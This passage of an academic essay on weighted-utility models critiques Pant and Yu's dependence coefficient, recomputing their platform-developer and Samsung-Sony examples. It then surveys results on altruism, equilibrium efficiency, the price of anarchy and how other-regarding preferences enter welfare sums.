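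The diagram shows that a dependency exists but not how strong it is, so *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* adds two numbers. Importance, $m_d$, is how much $d$ matters to the actor compared with its other goals. Analysts find it by asking people in the organisation, who might divide 100 points among their goals or compare the goals two at a time. Pant and Yu call the values of $m_d$ importance weights, but they are not weights on anyone's payoff. Criticality, between 0 and 1, is how hard the provider would be to replace. It is 1 for a sole provider and $1/n$ if there are $n$ equally good ones. If one provider is better than the rest or hard to leave, its criticality is between $1/n$ and 1.

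The coefficient for actor $i$'s dependence on actor $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\sum_d m_d \cdot \text{Dep}(i,j,d)\cdot \text{crit}(i,j,d)}{\sum_d m_d}$$

where Dep is 1 if $i$ depends on $j$ for $d$ and 0 if it doesn't. $D_{ij}$ is therefore the share of $i$'s goals, measured by importance, that rests on $j$, with a reduction wherever someone else could step in. Pant and Yu then use it as the weight $w_{ij}$ in the weighted utility function.

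For the material payoff $\pi_i$, they imagine that each actor starts with an endowment $e_i$ and invests an amount $a_i$ of it:

$$\pi_i = e_i - a_i + f_i(a_i) + \alpha_i\,\gamma\, g$$

Actor $i$ keeps all of the value $f_i(a_i)$ it creates alone. The actors also create joint value $\gamma g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of their investments (for two actors, $\sqrt{a_1 a_2}$) and $\gamma$ sets how much their efforts add to each other. Actor $i$'s share $\alpha_i$ of the joint value depends on its bargaining power.

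### The platform and the developer

Pant and Yu's worked example has one platform and one app developer, with these dependencies:

| Who depends | What it needs from the other | Importance | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access to the platform | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Developer | Being found by users | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Platform | Good apps | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Only the platform can grant access to itself, so its criticality for access is 1. The developer could also find users through outside advertising, which lowers the criticality for that need to 0.6. The platform has many other developers to choose from. The coefficients are

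$$D_{\text{dev}} = \frac{0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.6 + 0.4} = 0.84, \qquad D_{\text{plat}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5} = 0.1$$

The platform's coefficient looks wrong by the method's own rules. Pant and Yu give good apps an importance of 0.5 because the platform has other sources of value, but they leave those sources out of the denominator. The 0.5 therefore cancels, and the coefficient would be 0.1 whatever importance they had chosen. If the other sources make up the remaining 0.5, the coefficient should be 0.05.

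For the payoffs, Pant and Yu use $f_i = a_i^{0.75}$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, and give five sixths of the joint value to the platform and one sixth to the developer. They don't solve for the equilibrium, but their equations are enough to calculate it. The table assumes each side starts with 100 units, as in their simulations.

| Weights | Developer invests | Platform invests | Developer's payoff | Platform's payoff |
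|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 0.8 | 2.1 | 100.4 | 101.3 |
| 0.84 and 0.1 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 94.5 | 114.3 |

With the weights, the two sides invest far more and their total payoff rises. But the developer ends up with less than the 100 it would have kept by investing nothing. It receives one sixth of the joint value but behaves as if it received $\tfrac16 + 0.84 \times \tfrac56$, or 87%. That behaviour is sensible only if the developer really gains 84 cents, in some form the table leaves out, each time the platform gains a dollar.

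### Why Pant and Yu call the coefficient structural

Pant and Yu contrast $D$ with the parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's model of unequal payoffs. Those parameters describe a person's attitudes, so researchers have to estimate them from behaviour, and economists usually assume that they stay the same across situations. An analyst can compute $D$ from a dependency diagram before anyone makes a choice. $D$ also changes when the organisation changes. A firm that finds another supplier, divides its product into replaceable parts or renegotiates a service agreement lowers its $D$, even if its attitude towards its partner stays the same.

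*Interdependence Framework*, a page on the project's website, adds that two actors with identical personalities will have different coefficients if they occupy different positions in the network. Its example is a startup that makes apps for Apple's iOS. The startup cannot succeed if Apple's App Store fails, so it has a selfish reason to care about the store's health.

Weights derived from dependence, like those derived from shareholdings, have the advantage that they can be calculated in advance. But a shareholder receives a known fraction of the other firm's profit, whereas dependence does not in itself give an actor any share of its partner's gains. One still has to show that an actor with a $D$ of 0.84 gains 0.84 when its partner gains 1.

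### What the simulations test

Most of Pant and Yu's tests are simulations. In one, two identical actors each had 100 units to invest, and both coefficients rose in steps from 0 to 0.9. Equilibrium investment reportedly increased by 57% when $f$ was the power function $a^{0.75}$, and by 52% when it was the logarithmic function $20\ln(1+a)$. Pant and Yu conclude that interdependence encourages cooperation whichever function is used.

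The direction of this result follows from the formula. If an actor's investment benefits its partner, and its utility includes the partner's payoff, a larger $D$ makes investing more attractive. A simulation can check that a program calculates this correctly and show how large the effect is for particular numbers. But the calculation uses no data on firms' behaviour, so the result can't show that firms that depend on each other put weight on each other's payoffs.

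The reported increases also don't follow from the equations. To isolate the effect of $D$, Pant and Yu set $\gamma$ to zero, which removes the joint value and leaves

$$\pi_i = e_i - a_i + f_i(a_i)$$

Neither actor's investment now affects the other, so caring about the partner gives no reason to invest more. With the logarithmic function, each actor invests until an extra unit returns 1, which means $20/(1+a) = 1$ and $a = 19$, whether $D$ is 0 or 0.9. With the power function, $a$ is 0.32 in both cases. The 57% and 52% figures must come from a different set-up than the one Pant and Yu describe.

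### The Samsung–Sony case

The 2025 report's one empirical test is about S-LCD, a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels from 2004 to 2011 while selling competing televisions. Pant and Yu derived the coefficients from business histories. Sony needed Samsung's factories (importance 0.5, criticality 1.0) and production expertise (0.4 and 0.9). Samsung needed Sony's capital of about $2 billion (0.4 and 0.8), its promise to buy panels (0.35 and 0.7) and its brand (0.15 and 0.5). Each firm's other goals had an importance of 0.1 and didn't depend on the partner. These values give coefficients of 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung, which Pant and Yu round to 0.8 and 0.6 in their experiments.

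Pant and Yu scored the model out of 60 on how well it matched the history of the venture. The logarithmic version scored 58. Its investment rises by 41%, from 19 to 26.87, which is within their estimate of 15% to 50% for the historical increase. The power version scored 46, mainly because its investment rises by 166%. *SLCD-v0*, the Coopetition-Gym website's page on the simulated venture, calls the venture the "gold standard benchmark". Pant and Yu's 2026 manual raises the logarithmic version's score from 58 to 59.

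Some of this fit comes from tuning. Pant and Yu tried five values for the 20 in the logarithmic function and a range of values for $\gamma$, and they report the combination that scored best on this one case. They also report more than 22,000 trials and a p-value below 0.001. But the trials are runs of the model with varied inputs, and the significance tests compare the logarithmic version with the power version. Neither the trials nor the tests compare a model that includes $D$ with one that leaves it out.

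The table gives that comparison, calculated from the equations with the logarithmic function, $\gamma = 0.65$ and Pant and Yu's shares of the joint value, 55% for Samsung and 45% for Sony. The middle row uses the different coefficients on the project's website.

| Sony's $D$ | Samsung's $D$ | Average investment | Rise above 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 20.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 25.0 | 31.6% |
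| 0.8 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 40.5% |

All three increases fall between 15% and 50%. Two purely selfish firms would also invest more in a joint venture, because each gets a share of what the venture produces. About half of the increase that Pant and Yu report comes from those shares, and the historical range is too wide to show whether the other half happened. The case therefore supports the choice of the logarithmic function over the power function but gives almost no evidence that the firms' weights were 0.8 and 0.6 rather than zero.

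Pant and Yu also ask what would have happened if Sony had found another supplier of panels. Halving the criticality of Samsung's factories lowers Sony's coefficient from 0.86 to 0.61, and they estimate that Sony's stronger position would raise its share of the joint value from 45% to 51%. They predict that Sony's investment would rise from 22.9 units to 25.3, but their formula implies that it would fall from 27.4 to 26.1. This is because Sony's interest in each unit of joint value, counting its weight on Samsung's share, falls from $0.45 + 0.86 \times 0.55 = 0.92$ to $0.51 + 0.61 \times 0.49 = 0.81$. The 22.9 they start from is the average investment when both coefficients are zero.

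### Relying on a partner and gaining from its profit

$D$ measures how much an actor relies on its partner's actions, but the utility function uses it to weight the partner's payoff. An actor can depend heavily on a partner's actions without benefiting from the partner's payoff. A bakery may need the water company for everything it sells and have no other supplier, yet gain nothing when the company's profit rises.

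Sometimes the partner gains at the actor's expense. Suppose the platform raises its commission and takes another 100 dollars from the developer. With a weight of 0.84, the developer's utility falls by only $100 - 84 = 16$. The fall would be smaller if $D$ were higher, and zero at $D = 1$. Yet a developer with no alternative platform has the most reason to worry about higher commissions.

Or suppose the developer can do something that costs it 1 and gives the platform 2, such as rewriting its app to use a feature that the platform wants to promote. According to the formula, the developer should do it, because $0.84 \times 2 = 1.68$ is more than 1. In money, the developer gains only if more than half of the platform's 2 comes back to it. We can't infer from the developer's dependence on the platform whether that will happen. The platform would have granted access either way and might keep the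 2.

Adding these weights can also count the same dependence twice. In Pant and Yu's model, the developer's payoff $\pi_i$ already includes its share of the joint value, which grows when the platform invests. If the platform invests nothing, the joint value is zero and the developer's payoff falls. So $\pi_i$ already reflects how much the developer relies on the platform before anyone adds a weight. In the Samsung–Sony case, the joint value comes from the same panels that Sony depends on Samsung to make, and the shares $\alpha_i$ already reflect the nearly equal stakes the two firms held in the venture.

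Dependence also affects bargaining. Pant and Yu give the developer only a sixth of the joint value, partly because it depends so heavily on the platform. They then use the same dependence to make the developer care about the platform's five sixths. The bargaining step is plausible, since a firm with no alternatives usually has to accept worse terms, but having to accept them doesn't give the firm a reason to want the other side to earn more.

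The added term does not double count if it represents a benefit that $\pi_i$ leaves out. In the equilibrium with weights of 0.84 and 0.1, the developer is 5.9 worse off than in the selfish equilibrium and the platform is 13.1 better off. The developer would break even if about 45% of the platform's extra payoff eventually came back to it.

### When a linear weight is correct

Let $R_i$ be everything that actor $i$ eventually gets, and suppose that it consists of the material payoff in the model plus some later benefit that depends on the partner's payoff:

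$$R_i = \pi_i + \phi(\pi_j)$$

A selfish actor wants to maximise $R_i$. When $\pi_j$ rises by a small amount, $R_i$ rises by $\phi'(\pi_j)$ times that amount, so the correct weight is the slope $\phi'(\pi_j)$. The weight is constant only if $\phi$ is a straight line, $\phi(\pi_j) = c + k\pi_j$, in which case it is $k$.

The linear formula is exact only if the later benefit grows at a constant rate with the partner's payoff and doesn't depend on how the partner got that payoff. If the platform improves its tools when it earns more from advertising but not when it earns more from commissions, no single weight on its total profit is right.

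Even when all of this holds, the correct weight is $k$, and no term in the formula for $D$ measures $k$. A correct weight must also change with the units of the two payoffs, but $D$ stays at 0.84 whatever the units, because importance and criticality don't depend on them.

The most natural source of a later benefit is that the actors will deal with each other again. Suppose that each extra dollar the platform earns this month is worth $b$ dollars to the developer next month, perhaps because the platform spends some of it on better tools. Each month after that, the benefit shrinks to a fraction $\rho$ of what it was, and the developer values a dollar next month at $\delta$ dollars today. The weight is the sum of these benefits:

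$$w = \delta b + \delta^2 \rho b + \delta^3\rho^2 b + \dots = \frac{\delta b}{1 - \delta\rho}$$

With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.8$, a $b$ of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.40, and the act that costs the developer 1 and gives the platform 2 loses money. If $b$ is 0.2, the weight is 0.79 and the same act is profitable. A weight of 0.84 would require the platform to return about 21 cents on the dollar in the first month. An analyst might be able to estimate this figure from the platform's past spending, but not from a diagram of who depends on whom.

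The return can also be negative. Samsung and Sony sold competing televisions, so if Sony used its extra earnings from panels to cut the price of its sets, each dollar Sony gained could have cost Samsung money. $D$ is never below zero, a strange restriction in a model of firms that compete as well as cooperate.

Pant and Yu had earlier combined i* with game trees, which are diagrams of the possible sequences of moves. In *A Modeling Approach for Getting to Win-Win in Industrial Collaboration* (2019), they used this combination to search for strategies that benefit both sides, such as bringing in an intermediary. They note in *Towards Reasoning About Strategic Moves and Reciprocity With i\*, and Game Trees* that returning like for like can sometimes harm everyone involved. When a game tree includes the partner's response, the actor's own payoffs already include the benefits and harms of later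 moves, so the analyst doesn't need a weight to represent them.

### A partner that might fail

The startup that needs the App Store to survive suggests another source of later benefits. Suppose that the developer's future business is worth $L$ if the platform survives and nothing if it fails, and that the probability of failure, $p$, falls as the platform earns more. The developer's expected total is

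$$\pi_{\text{dev}} + \big[1 - p(\pi_{\text{plat}})\big]L$$

and its weight on the platform's payoff is $-p'(\pi_{\text{plat}})\,L$, the fall in the risk of failure per extra dollar multiplied by what the developer would lose.

Suppose a developer has future business worth 200,000 dollars on a platform close to bankruptcy. If another 1,000 dollars for the platform lowers its risk of failure by 0.3 percentage points, the developer gains 600 dollars on average, so its weight is 0.6. If the platform is secure, the same 1,000 dollars might lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage points. The developer then gains 2 dollars on average, and its weight is 0.002. The developer depends on the platform equally in both cases and has the same $D$.

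This is the case that $D$ fits best. Importance and criticality together roughly measure $L$, the amount an actor would lose if its partner disappeared. They don't measure how much a little more profit would help the partner survive. It may help a small supplier in trouble a great deal, but one startup's contribution makes practically no difference to Apple's survival, so the startup can depend completely on the App Store and still have no financial reason to give up anything for Apple's sake.

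### How preferences and judgment enter the coefficient

*Interdependence Framework* warns that $D$ "reflects structural necessity, not preference", but $D$ also depends on preferences, because its importance scores come from asking people what they want. Suppose a second developer has the same platform, contract and alternatives as the first, but cares as much about the pleasure of programming as about access and users combined. That pleasure doesn't depend on the platform, so the denominator doubles and her $D$ falls from 0.84 to 0.42.

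These preferences concern the developers' own goals and don't make $D$ a measure of affection. Affection can still influence $D$, because the method doesn't limit what a goal can be. If the owner of a family business lists "keep my cousin's workshop open" among her goals and only the cousin can achieve it, her fondness for him raises her $D$. Liking a partner can therefore raise $D$ legitimately by changing the goals on the list, even though the website gives "We like working with them, so D is high" as an example of faulty reasoning.

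Criticality also requires judgment, and the project's own documents assess it differently. According to the 2025 report, only Samsung could supply panels on the scale Sony needed. The report calculates coefficients of 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung, making Sony much more dependent, and the 2026 manual by Pant and Yu repeats those figures. The website cites the 2025 report as its source but makes Sony slightly less dependent than Samsung, with coefficients of 0.40 and 0.45, on the grounds that Sony could have turned to other suppliers.

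Both versions come with a score of 58 out of 60. The website may contain an error, since it shows no calculation for its coefficients. If both sets of figures are intended, the score gives no basis for choosing between them. The website also counts the venture's duration of seven to eight years as a correct prediction, although the model in the 2025 report does not include time.

The figures for platforms and developers also vary. The website's example gives the platform a coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the report. It gives the developer 0.80 in one place and 0.825 in another. These are teaching examples that nobody claims to have measured. But a platform with a coefficient of 0.35 would give up 1 unit of payoff for the developer to gain 3, and a platform with a coefficient of 0.1 would not, so differences of this size can change the model's predictions.

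### The best case for the coefficient

Pant and Yu acknowledge that estimating these inputs takes much judgment and that their 2025 model covers only one period. The second limitation can be used to defend their approach, because a one-period model leaves out all later gains and losses. A firm that depends heavily on its partner probably has more of these at stake than a firm that doesn't, so some positive weight may describe its interests better than a weight of zero. On this view, $D$ is a rough summary of long-run feedback that would be hard to model in detail.

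That defence is reasonable for ranking relationships or finding where a firm is exposed. An analyst could use $D$ to decide which partners to examine more closely, then estimate how much of their gains would come back to the firm. But the defence doesn't justify using 0.84 as the rate at which the developer should trade its own money for the platform's. That would require $D$ to match the rate at which gains come back across many real relationships, which Pant and Yu have not tested.

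$D$ can also be a design parameter. Someone who writes a program to act for the developer, or who sets the objectives of two departments in the same company, can put a weight on the other side's payoff to get more cooperation. The weight is then part of the instructions, so it doesn't have to equal any existing rate of return. A dependency diagram may be a sensible place to start, but the designer could just as well use 0.5 for both sides if that gave better results. The developer would still have reason to ask who loses out, since in Pant and Yu's example a weight of 0.84 leaves it with 94.5 of the 100 units it started with.

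## What the weights do to cooperation and to judgments of welfare

We can predict how a game will go without knowing where the weights come from, provided that they are fixed and all the players know them. A Nash equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks outcomes and gambles. If Ada and Bo each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's profit, they play Chicken whether they are friends or have signed a contract to give each other a third of their profits. The source of the weights matters when we ask whether the players end up better off.

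### How much weight cooperation needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how far a game's incentives are from producing the best total result. They add the same fraction $\alpha$ of the total payoff to every player's own payoff:

$$r_i = \pi_i + \alpha(\pi_1 + \dots + \pi_n)$$

The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Despite its name, it is a property of the game rather than of its players.

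In the shopkeepers' game, joint cooperation has the highest total, 6. If Bo cooperates, Ada gets $3 + 6\alpha$ by cooperating and $5 + 5\alpha$ by defecting, so she cooperates once $\alpha$ reaches 2. With two players, $r_1 = (1+\alpha)\pi_1 + \alpha\pi_2$, which corresponds to a weight of

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

A selfishness level of 2 is therefore a weight of 2/3, the upper threshold found earlier.

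Paying each owner an extra amount equal to twice the total profit would take money that the shops don't have. Apt and Schäfer also give a version with a fixed budget, which divides every $r_i$ by $1 + \alpha n$ so that the new payoffs add up to the old total. With $\alpha = 2$ and $n = 2$, Ada gets a fifth of her own profit plus two fifths of the total, or $0.6\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2$, as in the 60/40 contract.

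The effect of group size depends on the game. If cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives $b$ to each of the others, the selfishness level is $c/[b(n-1)-c]$, and the matching weight is $c/[b(n-1)]$. For the farmers Anil and Bala, with $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, the weight is 1/2. A third farmer would lower it to 1/4, because each act of cooperation would help two people. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among them. If the organiser doubles the pot, each player needs a weight of 1/3 in a group of four and 4/9 in a group of ten, because players get back less of their own contribution in a larger group.

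In Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities, the selfishness level is infinite. In the earlier example, with a price of $12 - q_1 - q_2$ and no costs, total profit is highest when the firms produce 6 units in total. With a common weight $w$, each firm produces $12/(3+w)$, which is more than 3 unless $w$ is 1. No finite $\alpha$ gives a weight of 1.

A game's selfishness level shows when at least one equilibrium is as good as possible. Other equilibria may be much worse, and raising the weights can create new ones.

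### When more weight makes things worse

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), the economist Kenneth Corts argues that altruism does not always raise total welfare. One of his two arguments is that altruists can face coordination problems that selfish people would not.

Suppose Ada and Bo each own a shop, and both use a delivery service that costs 3,000 dollars a month, split equally between the shops that use it. A new service costs 1,000 dollars a month, split the same way. Each owner decides whether to switch without knowing the other's choice. If Ada is selfish, she switches whatever Bo does, because she pays 500 dollars instead of 3,000 if he switches and 1,000 instead of 1,500 if he stays. The same is true of Bo, so if both are selfish, the only equilibrium is for both to switch.

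With weights of 1/2, Ada counts Bo's costs at half. If she switches and he stays, he pays the full 3 alone. Her weighted cost is $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ if she switches and $1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25$ if she stays, so she stays. Both owners staying is now an equilibrium, in which they pay 3 between them instead of 1. Both switching is also an equilibrium, but an owner who switches alone raises the other's bill.

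A different kind of concern would solve this problem. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares altruists with "moralists", who put weight on what their own payoff would be if others acted as they do. A moralist who considers switching imagines Bo switching too, which makes the new service look even cheaper, so she switches regardless of what she expects him to do.

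Corts also argues that people who care somewhat about each other, but more about themselves, can do worse than selfish people even without a coordination problem. For example, suppose Ada's shop earns 10 and Bo's earns 9. Bo can repair his roof now for 3. If he spends that money on himself instead, the roof will fail, and an emergency repair will cost 4, which by then only Ada can afford. Without the emergency repair, Bo loses all 9.

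A selfish Ada would not pay for an emergency repair, so Bo repairs the roof himself, and Ada ends up with 10 and Bo with 6. If each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, Ada would pay, because paying gives her a utility of $6 + 4.5 = 10.5$ and not paying gives her 10. Bo foresees this and leaves the roof to her, which gives him a utility of $9 + 3 = 12$ rather than the $6 + 5 = 11$ he would get from repairing it. Ada ends up with 6 and Bo with 9, so their total payoff falls from 16 to 15.

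This happens at any common weight between 4/9 and 3/4. Below 4/9, Ada would refuse to pay, and above 3/4, Bo would care too much about her to take advantage. Alger and Weibull describe a related result about saving for old age from a 1988 paper by Assar Lindbeck and Weibull. People save too little when they expect others to help them, and everyone would gain if they could all commit not to help.

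### Threats that altruists won't carry out

Ada's threat not to pay kept Bo honest, and her concern for him removed that threat. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal.

This can affect long-term cooperation. Suppose Ada and Bo play the advertising game every month and agree to cooperate until one of them defects, after which both will defect forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the owners' patience, $\delta$, the value today of one unit of utility next month.

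Concern for each other has two opposing effects. It makes defecting less tempting, because defecting hurts the other owner, but it can also make the punishment hard to believe. Alger and Weibull work through an example whose payoffs are exactly twice those of the shops. When the weight is at most 1/4, grim trigger sustains cooperation if

$$\delta \geq \frac{2-3w}{4-w}$$

Selfish owners need a $\delta$ of at least 1/2 to sustain cooperation with grim trigger, and owners with weights of 1/4 need only 1/3, so a little altruism helps. But at weights between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails no matter how patient the owners are. An owner with such a weight would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too, so neither believes that the other will keep up the punishment. At weights above 2/3, they cooperate without any threat.

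But Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, and in this example another punishment works. At a weight of 1/2, the owners could agree that whoever defects must pay for the advertising alone from then on. This is one of the equilibria of Chicken, so neither would gain by deviating from it. If Ada defects, her utility is 5 that month and 2.5 in every later month, compared with 4.5 a month if she cooperates. She cooperates if $\delta$ is at least 1/5, so these owners need less patience than selfish ones.

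Povey (2020) separates three effects of altruism in a model of punishment. Altruists are less tempted to harm others, less willing to punish, and less hurt by punishments that benefit someone else. For example, when Ada pays for the advertising alone, her shop earns nothing, but she still gets some satisfaction from Bo's 5. The net effect depends on the game and on the punishments available, so what Bernheim and Stark describe can happen between altruists but is not a general rule.

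The source of the weights can also matter here, because a contract can be cancelled. Suppose the owners care only about money, and their weights of 1/2 come from a contract to share a third of their profits. If either can cancel it after a betrayal, they return to the original prisoner's dilemma, where both defecting forever is a believable threat. Ada would then earn 3⅓ in the month she defects and 1 a month afterwards, instead of 3 every month, so a $\delta$ of 1/7 is enough to keep her cooperating. A friend can't cancel her affection in the same way, though it may fade.

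### Altruism and the price of anarchy

Computer scientists have studied how bad equilibria can get across whole classes of games, using a measure called the price of anarchy. When players have costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 2 means that the total can be twice as high as necessary. When players have payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium.

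*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) derives or reports the following bounds for players who all put the same weight $w$ on everyone else.

| Class of game | Selfish players | Common weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion: delay on each road or machine rises in a straight line with its number of users | 5/2 | $(5+4w)/(2+w)$, rising to 3 |
| Cost sharing: $n$ players split the cost of what they use | $n$ | $n/(1-w)$, rising without limit |
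| Utility games: total welfare grows by less and less as players add resources | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion in which everyone picks one item from the same list | 4/3 | $4/(3+w)$, falling to 1 |

The delivery services are a case of cost sharing with two players. The owners are in equilibrium when both stay with the old service if that service costs no more than $2/(1-w)$ times as much as the new one. Selfish owners may therefore pay up to twice as much as they need to, and owners with weights of 1/2 may pay up to four times as much as they need to.

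Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that one player's change of strategy can affect many others. Altruists are more reluctant to make changes that hurt others, so more situations are stable, including some bad ones. For the same reason, the best equilibrium tends to improve. According to Bilò's *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), the best equilibrium among selfish players in linear congestion games can have a total cost up to about 1.58 times the minimum. For altruists, Chen and colleagues bound this ratio at $2/(1+w)$, which falls to 1 when everyone counts others fully.

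Equilibria can be worse when players care unequally about one another. Bilò lets each player weight every other player differently, as long as no one counts another player more than themselves. The worst equilibrium can then have a social cost 17/3 (about 5.7) times the minimum, compared with 3 times when everyone cares fully about everyone. The bound is the same even if every weight is either 0 or 1 and all concern is mutual, as it might be among groups of friends.

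These are worst cases, and people may never reach the equilibria that produce them. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) reports that increasing altruism can lower the total payoff only at unstable equilibria. The delivery game has an unstable equilibrium in which each owner picks a service at random. At weights of 1/2, each switches with probability 1/12, and the two pay 3.14 on average. At weights of 1, the probability rises to 1/4, and they pay 3.25 because they more often use different services. This equilibrium is unstable because if either owner became slightly more likely to switch, the other would want to switch for certain. The equilibrium in which both stay is stable, and its cost remains 3 as the weights rise. This is only partly reassuring, because selfish owners would never have been in that equilibrium.

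### When concern is the only link

In all of these games, one player's action directly changes what another gets. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, instead consider situations where each person's utility depends only on their own action and other people's utilities. They prove that, whether people love or hate each other, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

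Suppose Ada and Bo have shops in different towns, so that neither can affect the other's profit, and each subtracts half of the other's utility from their own profit. Solving the two equations gives

$$U_1 = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\pi_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_2\right)$$

and the same for Bo with the profits swapped. Ada can change only $\pi_1$, so she makes it as large as possible, and Bo does the same with $\pi_2$. Ada would enjoy seeing Bo earn less, but for her to accept a loss of 1 he would have to lose at least 2, and he would then want her to lose at least 4. No pair of losses satisfies both of them.

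The theorem requires that utilities respond continuously to one another and that every combination of actions lead to a single set of utilities, without feelings that amplify each other endlessly. This excludes cases like Jamison's, in which two people each give the other's utility a weight of 2. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) prove a similar result for two people who add fractions $a$ and $b$ of each other's utility. Their result requires only that $ab$ be less than 1.

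The prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions, because Bo's advertising brings customers to Ada's shop regardless of what he gains from it. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite a prisoner's dilemma so that the players affect each other only through their utilities, but the rewritten version always breaks at least one of the conditions. Heifetz and colleagues find that, in earlier examples where loving people reached inefficient outcomes, someone's action directly affected someone else's welfare.

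The links between utilities can also be structural. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, each firm's profits raise national income, which increases demand for the other firms' products, even if the firms do not care about one another. Efficiency in the theorem refers to final utilities, which include agents' love and hate for one another, and it is not obvious that these are the utilities we should add up when we judge welfare.

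### Adding up utilities

Suppose that Ada puts a weight of 1/2 on Bo's profit and he puts none on hers. The sum of their utilities is

$$U_1 + U_2 = \left(\pi_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_2\right) + \pi_2 = \pi_1 + 1.5\pi_2$$

Bo's profit counts one and a half times in the sum of utilities, while Ada's counts once. If the city can raise either Ada's profit by 5 or Bo's by 4, raising Ada's adds more to the sum of profits, but raising Bo's adds more to the sum of utilities, 6 rather than 5.

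The problem disappears when everyone has the same weight on everyone else. Each payoff then counts $1 + (n-1)w$ times, so the sum of utilities ranks outcomes as the sum of payoffs does. Chen and colleagues mention this when explaining why they measure the price of anarchy in the original costs. They want to know how well the system performs, which doesn't depend on how people perceive its costs.

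With unequal weights, we have to decide whether the extra half belongs in the sum, and the two readings lead to different questions.

### Whether concern for others should count

If the weights are preferences, Ada's fondness for Bo may give the city an additional reason to help him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that a utilitarian who counts both counts some people twice.

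Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences from social utility. He later excluded all external preferences, including kind ones, because he wanted everyone's interests to have equal weight. If kind preferences counted, a person with many friends would matter more than a person with none. For example, ten people who each put a weight of 0.1 on Bo's profit would make it count twice, while the profit of someone with no friends would count once. Under his later rule, social utility for two players is $\pi_1 + \pi_2$.

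The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied in 1999 by distinguishing pure concern for others from enjoyment of their success. Ada's concern is pure if she wants Bo to do well without feeling any happier when he does, and Ng agreed that counting it would count Bo's welfare more than once. If she also enjoys his success, her enjoyment is part of her own welfare. If 0.2 of her weight of 0.5 reflects enjoyment and 0.3 reflects pure concern, the sum of their welfare is $\pi_1 + 1.2\pi_2$. Ng thought Harsanyi should have gone further and added up happiness instead of preferences.

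Harsanyi's worry about popular people applies to Ng's proposal too, since Bo's success still counts for more if his friends enjoy it. Ng can answer that each friend counts only once, for what that friend feels. This answer seems right if welfare is happiness, because a parent's joy at a child's recovery is as real as any other joy and it would be strange to leave it out. Someone who thinks public decisions should treat people equally, regardless of who likes them, may still prefer Harsanyi's rule.

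Economists who study altruism often divide utility differently. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, uses "felicity" for the part of utility that comes from a person's own economic well-being. He excludes relief from guilt because otherwise a person who gives money away to avoid feeling guilty would not count as altruistic. This is a sensible way to classify behaviour, but it doesn't show that guilt and relief are irrelevant to how well someone's life is going.

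### What a structural weight adds to welfare

On the structural reading, we have to find out whether anyone receives the amount that the weight represents.

The extra $0.5\pi_2$ in Ada's payoff may be real income. If the wholesaler pays her a bonus equal to half of Bo's profit, she can spend it, and the two owners' total income is $\pi_1 + 1.5\pi_2$. But the wholesaler is $0.5\pi_2$ poorer, so the total for everyone is still $\pi_1 + \pi_2$.

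Whether cooperation is beneficial overall can also depend on its effects on people outside the game. In the Cournot example, raising both firms' weights from 0 to 1 cuts their combined output from 8 units to 6 and raises their total profit from 32 to 36. Their customers' gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, falls from 32 to 18. The combined gain of firms and customers therefore falls from 64 to 54, even though the firms are cooperating perfectly.

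The amount may instead be a transfer that someone has already counted. Suppose Bo himself pays Ada half of his profit. She has $\pi_1 + 0.5\pi_2$ and he keeps $0.5\pi_2$, which add up to $\pi_1 + \pi_2$. To put Bo's utility in the standard form, with a weight of 1 on his own payoff, we would double it to $\pi_2$. The doubling doesn't affect predictions, but if we add up the utilities afterward, we count the half he gave away as both his and hers. To measure welfare, we have to add the incomes before rescaling.

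Common ownership raises a similar problem. A firm whose manager puts a weight of 0.31 on a rival's profit does not receive 31% of that profit. The investors who own both firms do earn money from the rival, but this money is already part of the rival's profit.

Finally, the weight may bring no benefit to anyone. In Pant and Yu's example, the app developer earns 5.9 less with the weights than without them, but its utility under the weighted formula rises from 185.5 to 190.5. The developer is better off by 5 if it gets back 84 cents of every extra dollar the platform earns, but if it gets nothing back, the rise is only a product of the formula.

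## How to tell a preference from a feature of the situation

Suppose an economist knows both shops' profits and watches Ada play the advertising game. She cooperates whatever she expects Bo to do, so her weight on his profit is at least 2/3. The economist still can't tell whether she likes him or has a contract with him, and watching her play the same game for another year won't help.

### What choices in one game reveal

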